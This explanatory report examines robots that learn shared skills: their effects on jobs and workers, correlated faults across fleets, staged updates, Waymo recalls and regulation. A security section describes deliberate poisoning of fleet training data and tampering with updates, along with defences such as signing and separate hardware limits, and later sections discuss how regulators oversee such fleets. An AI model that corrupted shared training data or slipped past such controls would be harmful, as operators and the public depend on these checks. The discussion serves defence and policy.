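*Robots, ICT and employment* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, offers one explanation for the mixed results. It compares industries in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2020. A large increase in robots (one standard deviation) was associated with employment growth that was 0.8 percentage points a year faster where investment in computers and communications was low, but 0.4 points slower where it was high. Robots with learned skills need cameras, networks and servers, so companies that use them may be more like the high-investment industries. However, the study's findings are correlations, and the robots in its data were of the older kind.

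Nearly all of this research uses data from before learned skills had reached more than a handful of factories. Most of the recent papers use data that end in 2020 or earlier, and the British data end in 2023. Robots that can learn a job from a few demonstrations might displace more people because they can do more kinds of work, but they might also cut prices further and create more jobs elsewhere. The old estimates can't show which effect will be larger.

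Official statistics show little so far about how robots that learn skills affect workers, because layoff figures don't record whether a robot took over the work and there are too few of these robots to affect national employment figures noticeably. A May 2026 live stream of Figure AI's humanoids sorting more than 10,000 packages caused public worry about warehouse jobs but no reported harm, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026).

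The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the robot industry, cites a more hopeful figure, the World Economic Forum's projection of 78 million additional jobs worldwide by 2030. That total also reflects population growth, the shift to green energy and other trends. In the same projection, robots and autonomous systems eliminate about five million more jobs than they create.

Robots also affect workers' health. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites studies in which workplace injuries fell as robots spread in the United States, Germany and Italy. In Norway, though, sick leave rose among factory workers. The paper also cites evidence that some people who lose their jobs to robots start claiming disability benefits, and they may never appear in unemployment figures.

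### Does retraining work?

Retraining is the most common response to job displacement, and its record is mixed. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) describes a large randomised trial of American job centres that gave some people access to government-funded training and others access only to counselling and job-search help. Over the next 30 months, access to training did not raise earnings. Some people without the funding found training elsewhere, so the trial may understate the value of training.

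Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) reports more encouraging results from an American programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so similar workers got different decisions partly by luck. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though by the end of that period their annual earnings were no longer higher.

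Programmes that train people for specific jobs with known vacancies seem to do better. In randomised trials that Katz and colleagues reviewed in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), earnings rose by 12% to 34%. But these programmes screen applicants and mostly serve low-paid workers rather than experienced people who have lost a trade.

Manual workers whose skills have lost their value may be most like those who can no longer use their skills because of an injury. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2023) found that injured manual workers in Denmark who went on to take a degree related to their earlier work ended up earning about 25% more than before the injury. But Denmark pays people while they study, and several years of support for each worker is hard to organise when thousands lose their jobs in the same month.

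### People who train the robots

Robots also create work for the people who teach them. In China, a writer for Understanding AI watched men in virtual-reality headsets steer humanoid robots that opened fridges, swept up rubbish and moved pillows. A 2024 Tesla job advertisement offered $25.25 to $48 an hour for wearing a motion-capture suit and walking for more than seven hours a day.

Robot operators can earn far less when they work from another country. Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila supervised about 50 shelf-stocking robots each in Japanese convenience stores and earned $250 to $315 a month. Moving manual work across borders this way could displace people in rich countries before robots can do the job alone, while creating jobs in poorer countries.

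Many of these jobs may not last. In the phone-packing experiment, marking attempts and resetting tables might have needed about one person for every four robots, but a factory that uses the finished policy needs neither in the same way. The demand for remote operators depends on two trends that work against each other:

operators on duty = robots in use × share of time under human control

If robots need an operator 4.5% of the time, as in the later phone-packing recordings, a million robots would need at least 45,000 operators at any moment. If that share fell to 0.5%, the same robots would need 5,000, and 45,000 operators could support nine million robots.

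Workers who are recorded to train robots may be helping to build their own replacements. A cleaner who wears a camera is paid once for the hours, while the developer can copy the resulting skill indefinitely. Little public information exists about what these workers earn or agree to. EconoTimes quotes 100 yuan (about $14) an hour for filming, but this is a production cost, not a wage.

Workers can't easily consent freely when their employer asks, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. European data-protection authorities therefore consider such consent unlikely to be valid in most cases. Withdrawing consent later also has limited effect, because a company can delete a video but will find it much harder to remove the video's influence from weights that thousands of robots already use. Cameras worn on the head also record customers, colleagues and the insides of people's homes.

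One proposal is to pay recorded workers a royalty. Hollywood actors won a partial precedent in 2023, when their union's contract required consent and payment for digital replicas. The main objection is that nobody can tell how much one person's recording contributed to a skill. A fund that pays for each hour recorded would avoid this problem. If a developer with NVIDIA's 402,730 hours of head-camera video paid $10 million a year into such a fund, each recorded hour would earn about $25 a year, and 100 hours would earn about $2,500 a year. However, developers could avoid the royalty by buying recordings in countries that don't require it.

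### Will the largest fleet win?

The owners of robots may gain more than the workers who train them, especially if a few companies control most of the data. Working robots collect the data for better robots, and this loop could favour whichever company is already ahead, according to Understanding AI.

The advantage of a larger fleet should fade for common situations. If the correlation is 0.1, the earlier formula for overlapping data implies that a million similar robots supply only as much variety as ten independent ones, which is barely more than 96 similar robots supply. A company with 1,000 robots in varied places could therefore learn more than one with 100,000 robots in identical warehouses.

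A larger fleet's advantage is much greater in rare situations. If a situation occurs once in ten million attempts and each robot makes 200 attempts a day, a fleet of 100,000 robots will encounter it about twice a day, and a fleet of 1,000 about once every 50 days. Where customers demand extremely reliable robots, the company with the smaller fleet may go out of business before it collects enough data on these situations.

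Open datasets and open weights reduce this advantage, and so would rules that give customers control over their robots' data. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, lets users of connected machines obtain the data and share it with other companies. But those companies are not allowed to use it to develop a competing product, which is what a rival robot maker would want to do. A stronger right to share could help smaller developers, but it could also expose factories' secrets and weaken the incentive to collect data.

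### Policies for displaced workers

A tax on robots would slow their adoption and raise money for the people they harm. Supporters can point to *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), in which Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxes labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 10% or less. The main risk is that a country that taxes robots could lose jobs to one that doesn't. In the Dutch results, firms with robots grew while employment at their competitors fell, and the same could happen between countries. Officials would also have to define a robot, which is difficult because a dishwasher and a humanoid robot can both replace a person washing dishes. Taxing labour less would correct some of the imbalance in tax rates without requiring a definition, but it would reduce government revenue.

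Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a job that pays less. An American programme for workers aged 50 and over covered half the gap for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total. Wage insurance suits people who would struggle to finish a long course before retirement. It doesn't help those who can't find a job, so it would fail if robots learned most of the other jobs they could do.

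A higher minimum wage protects the pay of people who keep their jobs, but it also makes robots cheaper relative to workers. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that links higher minimum wages to faster robot adoption in manufacturing. German researchers found that adoption responded most strongly in plants where many people did simple, routine manual work. Brynjolfsson's team did not track the displaced workers, so the paper can't show whether those workers ended up worse off.

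Governments can also make dismissals more expensive or require companies to give long notice. This gives employers a reason to move people to new tasks, as many German plants did, and spreads job losses over a longer period. In the example above, spreading the losses over five years reduced the peak number of people searching for work from 375,000 to 75,000. But protecting existing workers may leave fewer jobs for young people. Dauth and colleagues think firing costs helped German factory workers keep their jobs, while the plants hired fewer young people.

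## Controlling robots that share updates

One update can give thousands of robots a new skill or a new fault in an evening. Robots that run the same policy have the same weights, so a situation that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. Human workers are less exposed to this risk. For example, packers who learned the job from different colleagues have different bad habits, so they rarely all make the same mistake at once.

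### One fault a day or ten thousand at once

Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1-in-10,000 chance per day of a serious fault, such as freezing with a heavy load in the gripper. The average number of faults is

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 per day

If the faults are independent, for example because motors wear out at different times, the owner will see roughly one a day. More than a third of days will have none, and a day with five or more will come about once every nine months, so a small repair team can cope.

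Suppose that the fault is in the shared policy and that a condition affecting every robot triggers it, such as a network failure or a date that the software handles wrongly. If the condition arises on one day in 10,000, the robots still average one fault a day. But the owner will typically see no faults for many years (27 on average) and then lose all 10,000 robots at once.

Most fleets are somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the faults of any two robots, n the number of robots and p the daily chance of a fault, the variance of the daily total is

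n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a day's total usually strays from the average. It is about 1 fault when the correlation ρ is 0, about 10 when ρ is only 0.01, and about 100 when ρ is 1. The part in square brackets is the same factor that made 96 similar robots equivalent to about nine independent ones when they were collecting data.

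Whether simultaneous faults do more harm than scattered ones depends on the job. A chain of shops can tolerate half-empty shelves for a day, but a hospital that relies on robots to deliver medicines needs spare robots, and spares that run the same policy will stop too.

Remote help has a similar weakness, because many robots can need it at once. If 10,000 robots each need a person's help 0.5% of the time, about 50 operators can handle the average load. If all the robots need one minute of help at the same moment, those 50 operators will take more than three hours to reach the last one. In December 2025, power cuts in San Francisco left Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

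### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call reliance on one shared system algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of genetically identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a less obvious harm that can occur even if nothing breaks down.

In one model of hiring, two employers choose from the same applicants. Each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate human evaluators. Each employer may do better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both can end up with worse employees on average than if they had kept their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the employer that picks second takes the next applicant on the same list. A separate evaluation would have added new information and given applicants whom the algorithm underrated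 another chance.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It derives a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

Neither result applies directly to robots. In the hiring models, firms compete for the same applicants, but 10,000 robots that each pack their own boxes aren't competing for anything. Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn that a system can be the better choice for every single user and still make all of them worse off together, and this does apply to robots. A factory that compares two policies by average success rate will pick the more reliable one, and has little reason to care that every other factory has picked it too.

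### What a clean test record proves

The rule that n clean attempts put the failure rate below about 3/n comes from a short calculation. If a robot's true failure rate is p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

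The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A robot that completes 120 attempts without a failure could therefore have a true failure rate of 2.5%. Its developers need 30,000 attempts without a failure to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000.

No published result from the 96-robot project comes near that standard. Its developers tested each of their five policies 120 times. The best score reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience* was 99.2%, or one failure, which puts the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 4%.

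A fleet can collect the missing evidence quickly. One robot, at two and a half minutes per box, would need 52 days of nonstop work to get through 30,000 boxes. The 96 robots, which finished about 24 attempts a minute, would need about 21 hours.

This works only if the policy stays the same throughout. During the 96-robot run it kept changing, and robots could be running different versions at the same time. If the day's 9,834 attempts had been divided equally among 20 versions (a hypothetical number), each version would have had about 490 attempts. Even if a version had never failed, its attempts would have shown only that its failure rate was below 0.6%. Tests of an older version are still some guide to a newer one, because most updates change little. But one round of further training cut the stool-assembly policy's success rate from 63.3% to 1.7%, so a developer can't assume that any particular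 update is minor.

Shared faults are much harder to rule out. A fleet of 10,000 robots completes 30,000 robot-days in three days. If no robot fails in that time, and faults are independent, the daily failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. But for a fault that a common condition sets off across the whole fleet, three clean days are only three trials. The upper bound on the daily chance of such a condition is then 63%, since

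1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

It would take 82 years of waiting to prove that the condition arises less than once in 10,000 days, and more robots wouldn't shorten the wait if the condition affects them all alike. Testers can instead create unusual conditions by cutting the network connection, dimming the lights or supplying a bad batch of boxes. These tests help a great deal, but only with the conditions testers think of.

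### Releasing an update in stages

Since tests can't exclude every fault, careful developers limit how many machines run a new version before they know more about it. A typical staged release might look like this:

1. Engineers run the new policy in simulation and on old recordings, and compare its commands with those of the current policy.
2. They install it on 100 of the 10,000 robots, at several different sites.
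3. They compare those robots with the rest of the fleet, looking at dropped objects, unexpected stops and calls for help.
4. If nothing looks wrong, they extend the release to 1,000 robots and then to all of them. If something does, they put the previous version back.

Suppose the new version contains a fault that occurs once in 1,000 robot-days on average. If a fleet of 10,000 robots received it all at once, there would be about ten faults on the first day. If only 100 robots received it, the developer would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one fault within ten days and a 95% chance within 30 days, with an average of three faults over the 30 days. Giving it to 1,000 robots would provide the same evidence in three days.

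A fault can occur without anyone noticing it. If the robots already stop for harmless reasons once in 100 robot-days, the same 1,000 robot-days will include about ten harmless stops, give or take three. One extra stop caused by a fault would not stand out in the total, so someone has to look at what happened each time.

A staged release also can't reveal a fault that appears only under conditions that arise after the last stage. It delays repairs as well as faults, so when the current version is dangerous, each extra week spent on the early stages leaves most of the fleet running it.

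To go back to an earlier version, the developer needs only the old weights and the software and settings that go with them, but the old version may lack a safety fix that came with the new one. If the fleet is still learning, the shared training data will also contain recordings made under the faulty version, and the developer has to remove them or risk teaching the fault again. A robot should also be able to restore the old version without a network connection, in case the update breaks it.

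### Robotaxi recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The report counts as a recall even if no car goes to a garage. Waymo (2024) explained that its first recall notice told the public about a software update it had begun sending to its cars in December 2023. Companies write these reports themselves, but they have to give dates, software versions and numbers of vehicles, so the reports are probably the best public record of how faults and repairs spread through a fleet of robots.

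The case behind that first notice is a clear example of a shared error. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, angled across two lanes. A Waymo car misjudged how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, and it may well be, but any Waymo car that came up behind the pickup was likely to make the same wrong prediction.

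Errors at motorway roadworks came in clusters as well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five events on 19 April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In each case, only the cars that encountered the triggering conditions made the error, as usually happens when a fleet spread over several cities shares a fault.

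An update can also introduce an error. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. One side effect was that a car that had stopped for a school bus could conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on while children might still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the sequence:

- The release is dated 20 August, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September.
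- The first known event happened on 22 September, after the wide release.
- In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.
- On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November, all 3,067 affected cars received it in steps.

The gradual release evidently didn't catch the fault. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the repair of the last car. In that time, police issued 12 citations, and no car hit anyone because of the fault. Going back to the previous release would presumably have removed the fault sooner, but it would also have removed any improvements in the new one.

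The same episode shows how well a fleet can expose a rare error. NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and concluded from this and its discussions with the company that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. The 12 citations fell within seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. A single car at the fleet's average pace would have driven for more than 30 years per citation, and its owner might never have seen a pattern. (Citations probably undercount the incidents.)

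Waymo repaired some software faults quickly. In May 2024, one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The error required an unlikely combination of conditions, including a pole standing within the roadway, a map that showed no hard edge around it, and software that rated the damage from hitting it as low. Sixteen days after the crash, all 672 affected cars had new software and a corrected map (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024). Reducing collisions with chains and gates took far longer. Waymo's cars hit such barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, and the release that made these collisions much rarer took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

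A company can restrict a fleet of cars sooner than it can fix them, because a restriction only has to stop the cars from doing something. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo barred all 3,791 cars from certain places and weather conditions that same day. The company was still developing the final fix when it filed the report more than two weeks later.

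Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, paused its entire driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, two days after California suspended its permits. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The car braked but still struck the person. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the person forward, when it should have stayed where it was. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software. Cruise installed the corrected version on its supervised test cars first and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they drove again.

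Sending a fix to every car doesn't guarantee that the fix works. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into a 12 January school-bus incident and similar ones in Austin.

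The roadworks problem also came back. Waymo had updated its cars by the end of June, but they entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the new incidents came after corrective action for similar incidents in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country.

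Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other after a collision at a junction where a police officer, briefly hidden from the car's view, was directing traffic. It had finished the update for the traffic-control problem on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

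| Waymo recall filed | Cars | Error | Fix on every affected car |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged a pickup under tow | 12 January 2024 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | 6 June 2024 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entered a flooded road | Restriction only, 20 April 2026 |
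| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway roadworks | 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Restriction only |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandled police directions | 6 November 2026 |

The number of cars that one error can affect grew tenfold in less than three years. Waymo's crash rate is low even including the crashes these errors caused during the period the rate covers. But an average over millions of miles shows little about how failures cluster.

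### Bad data and security flaws

When robots pool their experience, bad data from one can make all the others worse. Most bad data will probably be accidental. If a tired operator in the phone-packing experiment marks a toppled lid as a success, the recording joins the examples to imitate. Because the method searches for successes that resemble recent failures, it may give this mislabeled failure extra weight. The paper doesn't measure how sensitive the method is to such mistakes, but a few among thousands of attempts should matter little.

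Someone could also corrupt the data deliberately, tamper with an update, or exploit a flaw in the robots' network software. The central server needs the most protection, since every robot accepts what it sends. Developers have several defences:

- They can accept recordings only from robots they recognise, and limit how much any one robot or site contributes.
- They can sign each update digitally, so that a robot rejects a file that someone else made or altered.
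- They can keep a record of which recordings went into which version, so that they can take out the bad ones and retrain.
- They can put the emergency stop and the limits on speed and force in separate hardware that policy updates can't change.

A signature proves only where a file came from. Robots will receive a harmful update with a valid signature if an intruder has got into the developer's systems or the training data was bad. Testing before release helps, but a policy that misbehaves only in rare circumstances can pass hundreds of tests, as the 3/n rule implies. Separate hardware limits are the best protection against harmful updates because they work whatever the policy does.

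Sending changes to the robots' weights instead of recordings gives a fleet more privacy but makes it harder for the developer to spot a bad contribution. A person can watch a suspicious video, but nobody can tell from looking at a few billion small adjustments that one site has been teaching the robots to drop lids.

### Rules for machines that change after sale

Product-safety law is traditionally based on the assumption that customers use a machine as the manufacturer assessed it. A robot that gets new skills every month doesn't fit this assumption, and lawmakers have tried several ways to address the problem.

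The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour". In their risk assessment, manufacturers must consider how such a machine is meant to change during its life. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Manufacturers must also make it possible to trace which versions of safety software were uploaded in the past five years.

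An independent body has to assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform a safety function, such as a network that detects a person and stops the arm. A robot that packs phones behind a fence, with a conventional sensor that cuts the power when someone opens the gate, would probably not need this assessment, however often its policy changed. That is sensible as long as the fence protects people, but the rule is less reassuring for a humanoid in a kitchen, where safety depends much more on what the policy does.

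The Regulation also says that anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. This is a change that the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned, and that creates a hazard calling for new protective measures. It is hard to decide what counts as planned. A manufacturer could say that it always intended its robots to learn new tasks, but it can hardly have assessed the risk of handling knives if it expected them to handle only phones.

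The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems similarly. If a system keeps learning after sale, any substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider set out the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Providers must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's own flawed outputs become its training data. This risk applies directly to robots that imitate their own successes. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that these duties have been delayed. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

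UN Regulation 156 directly covers software updates for cars. A manufacturer needs a certified update management system that tracks the software on each type of vehicle and checks whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authorities before releasing the update. If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. That recovery requirement wouldn't have helped with the school buses, because Waymo's August release installed successfully. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles, so regulators mostly step in after a release.

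ISO 10218, the international safety standard for factory robots, has one part for the robot and another for the whole installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. The 2025 revision states more explicitly how reliable safety functions such as speed limits and protective stops must be, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. If these functions work regardless of what the policy commands, the developer can update the policy without weakening them. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot is harder to make safe this way because it may fall on someone when its power goes off.

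Medical device regulation may offer the most developed model for controlling updates to learned skills. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan sets out the changes the maker intends to make, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. Other changes generally need one if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

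For the phone packer, such a plan might allow retraining for new box sizes at the same speeds and forces. It could require 3,000 clean attempts on robots that supplied no training data, a repeat of all the old tests, and a release to 100 robots first. Packing glass bottles would need separate approval. An inspector can't examine a new set of weights every few minutes, so the inspector would approve the procedure once and then check that the developer follows it.

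The approach suits narrow skills best. Software that detects tumours in scans has one kind of output, and doctors can check it against known cases. A plan for a general-purpose robot that listed "new household tasks" as a permitted change would give the regulator almost nothing to assess. The developer would have to divide those tasks into smaller classes, each with its own tests, and that would delay the release of skills that the robot may have learned in half an hour.

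### Central control and its alternatives

A developer that updates all its robots from one place can also repair or stop them from there. Waymo could restrict its whole fleet on the day one car drove into floodwater, and California had to deal with only one company to get hundreds of cars off its freeways. If each car had belonged to a different owner who chose when to update, some might still be running the software that mishandled school buses.

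But the same arrangement makes the developer a single point of failure. A bad release, a security breach or a server fault can affect every robot. Where the policy runs on cloud servers, as it did for the phone packers, the robots can't work without those servers. A developer can also go out of business. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, no customers were left with unsupported cars, because Cruise and General Motors owned them all. Factories that have bought thousands of robots could lose their source of updates if the developer closed.

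The shared update system is also a single point of control. Whoever can update the robots can decide what they will and won't do, for commercial or political reasons as well as for safety. A government could order a domestic developer to disable robots abroad, or a company could withdraw a skill until customers pay more. This power grows with the share of essential work that the robots do. Good engineering doesn't limit it, but contracts, competition and laws that let owners keep a working version might.

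One alternative is to split the fleet between two separately developed policies, which makes partial failures more frequent but total failure extremely unlikely. If 5,000 robots run each policy, and each policy has its own fault that stops all of its robots one day in 10,000, half the fleet will stop about once every 14 years. The whole fleet will stop on only one day in 100 million.

That calculation holds only if the two policies fail independently, and separately written software often doesn't. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two robotaxi companies with separate software may offer a parallel, since both had trouble with similar shapes. Cruise recalled 300 cars in April 2023 because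 their software could misjudge how articulated buses and lorries move (*Ads software error may cause crash* (2023)), and eight months later Waymo's cars misjudged a pickup behind a tow truck.

Learned policies may be even more alike, since many developers start from the same few pretrained models and open datasets. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures overlap in failures by dividing the rate at which several systems all fail the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people and their errors are independent, 1% of people should be failed by both. If the actual figure is 6%, the ratio is six. Systems that shared training data consistently had more overlap. Publishing this ratio for robot policies would be useful, because a buyer who wants a backup needs to know how often it fails along with the original.

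Splitting the fleet also reduces the benefit of pooling, because each policy learns from half the robots. In the phone-packing experiment, smaller fleets produced less reliable policies.

For most uses, combining central training with local approval of updates looks better than either extreme. The developer trains one policy on everyone's experience, but each site tests an update before accepting it, keeps the last version it approved, and can stop its robots without the network. Urgent safety restrictions can skip the local test because they only remove abilities. Small businesses will probably install updates without testing them, as most people do with their phones, so local testing will mainly protect large customers that can afford it.

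### Can skills spread faster than oversight?

A new skill can technically reach every robot in minutes. If a regulator needs weeks or months to judge whether it is safe, the skill could be in use everywhere before the check is finished. In practice, though, Waymo took between five days and seven weeks to send its repairs to the whole fleet, mostly because it chose to go step by step, and a skill that needs new grippers or approval for each site will spread far more slowly.

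Regulators can evidently stop a fleet much faster than they can work out whether its software is good enough. California stopped Waymo's freeway driving two days after three cars had entered a closed lane, but NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school-bus fix almost a year after every car had received it.

If the law requires prior approval, a company can't legally release a new skill to its robots until a regulator approves it. Without that requirement, the skill can spread before any regulator has approved it, and the developer's own caution is the main safeguard during the first weeks. A middle course is to allow low-risk changes under a plan that a regulator has already approved, and to hold back only those that add new hazards.

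Overseeing robots after release also requires information about their failures. Robotaxi companies in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA. The school-bus errors caused no crashes, and the agency began its first inquiry into them after reports of robotaxis breaking traffic laws near school buses, according to The Straits Times. Robots in warehouses and homes have no comparable national reporting system, and fewer outsiders see them fail. An employer may report an injury without recording which version of a policy the robot was running, so accidents caused by the same fault at forty sites could appear unrelated.
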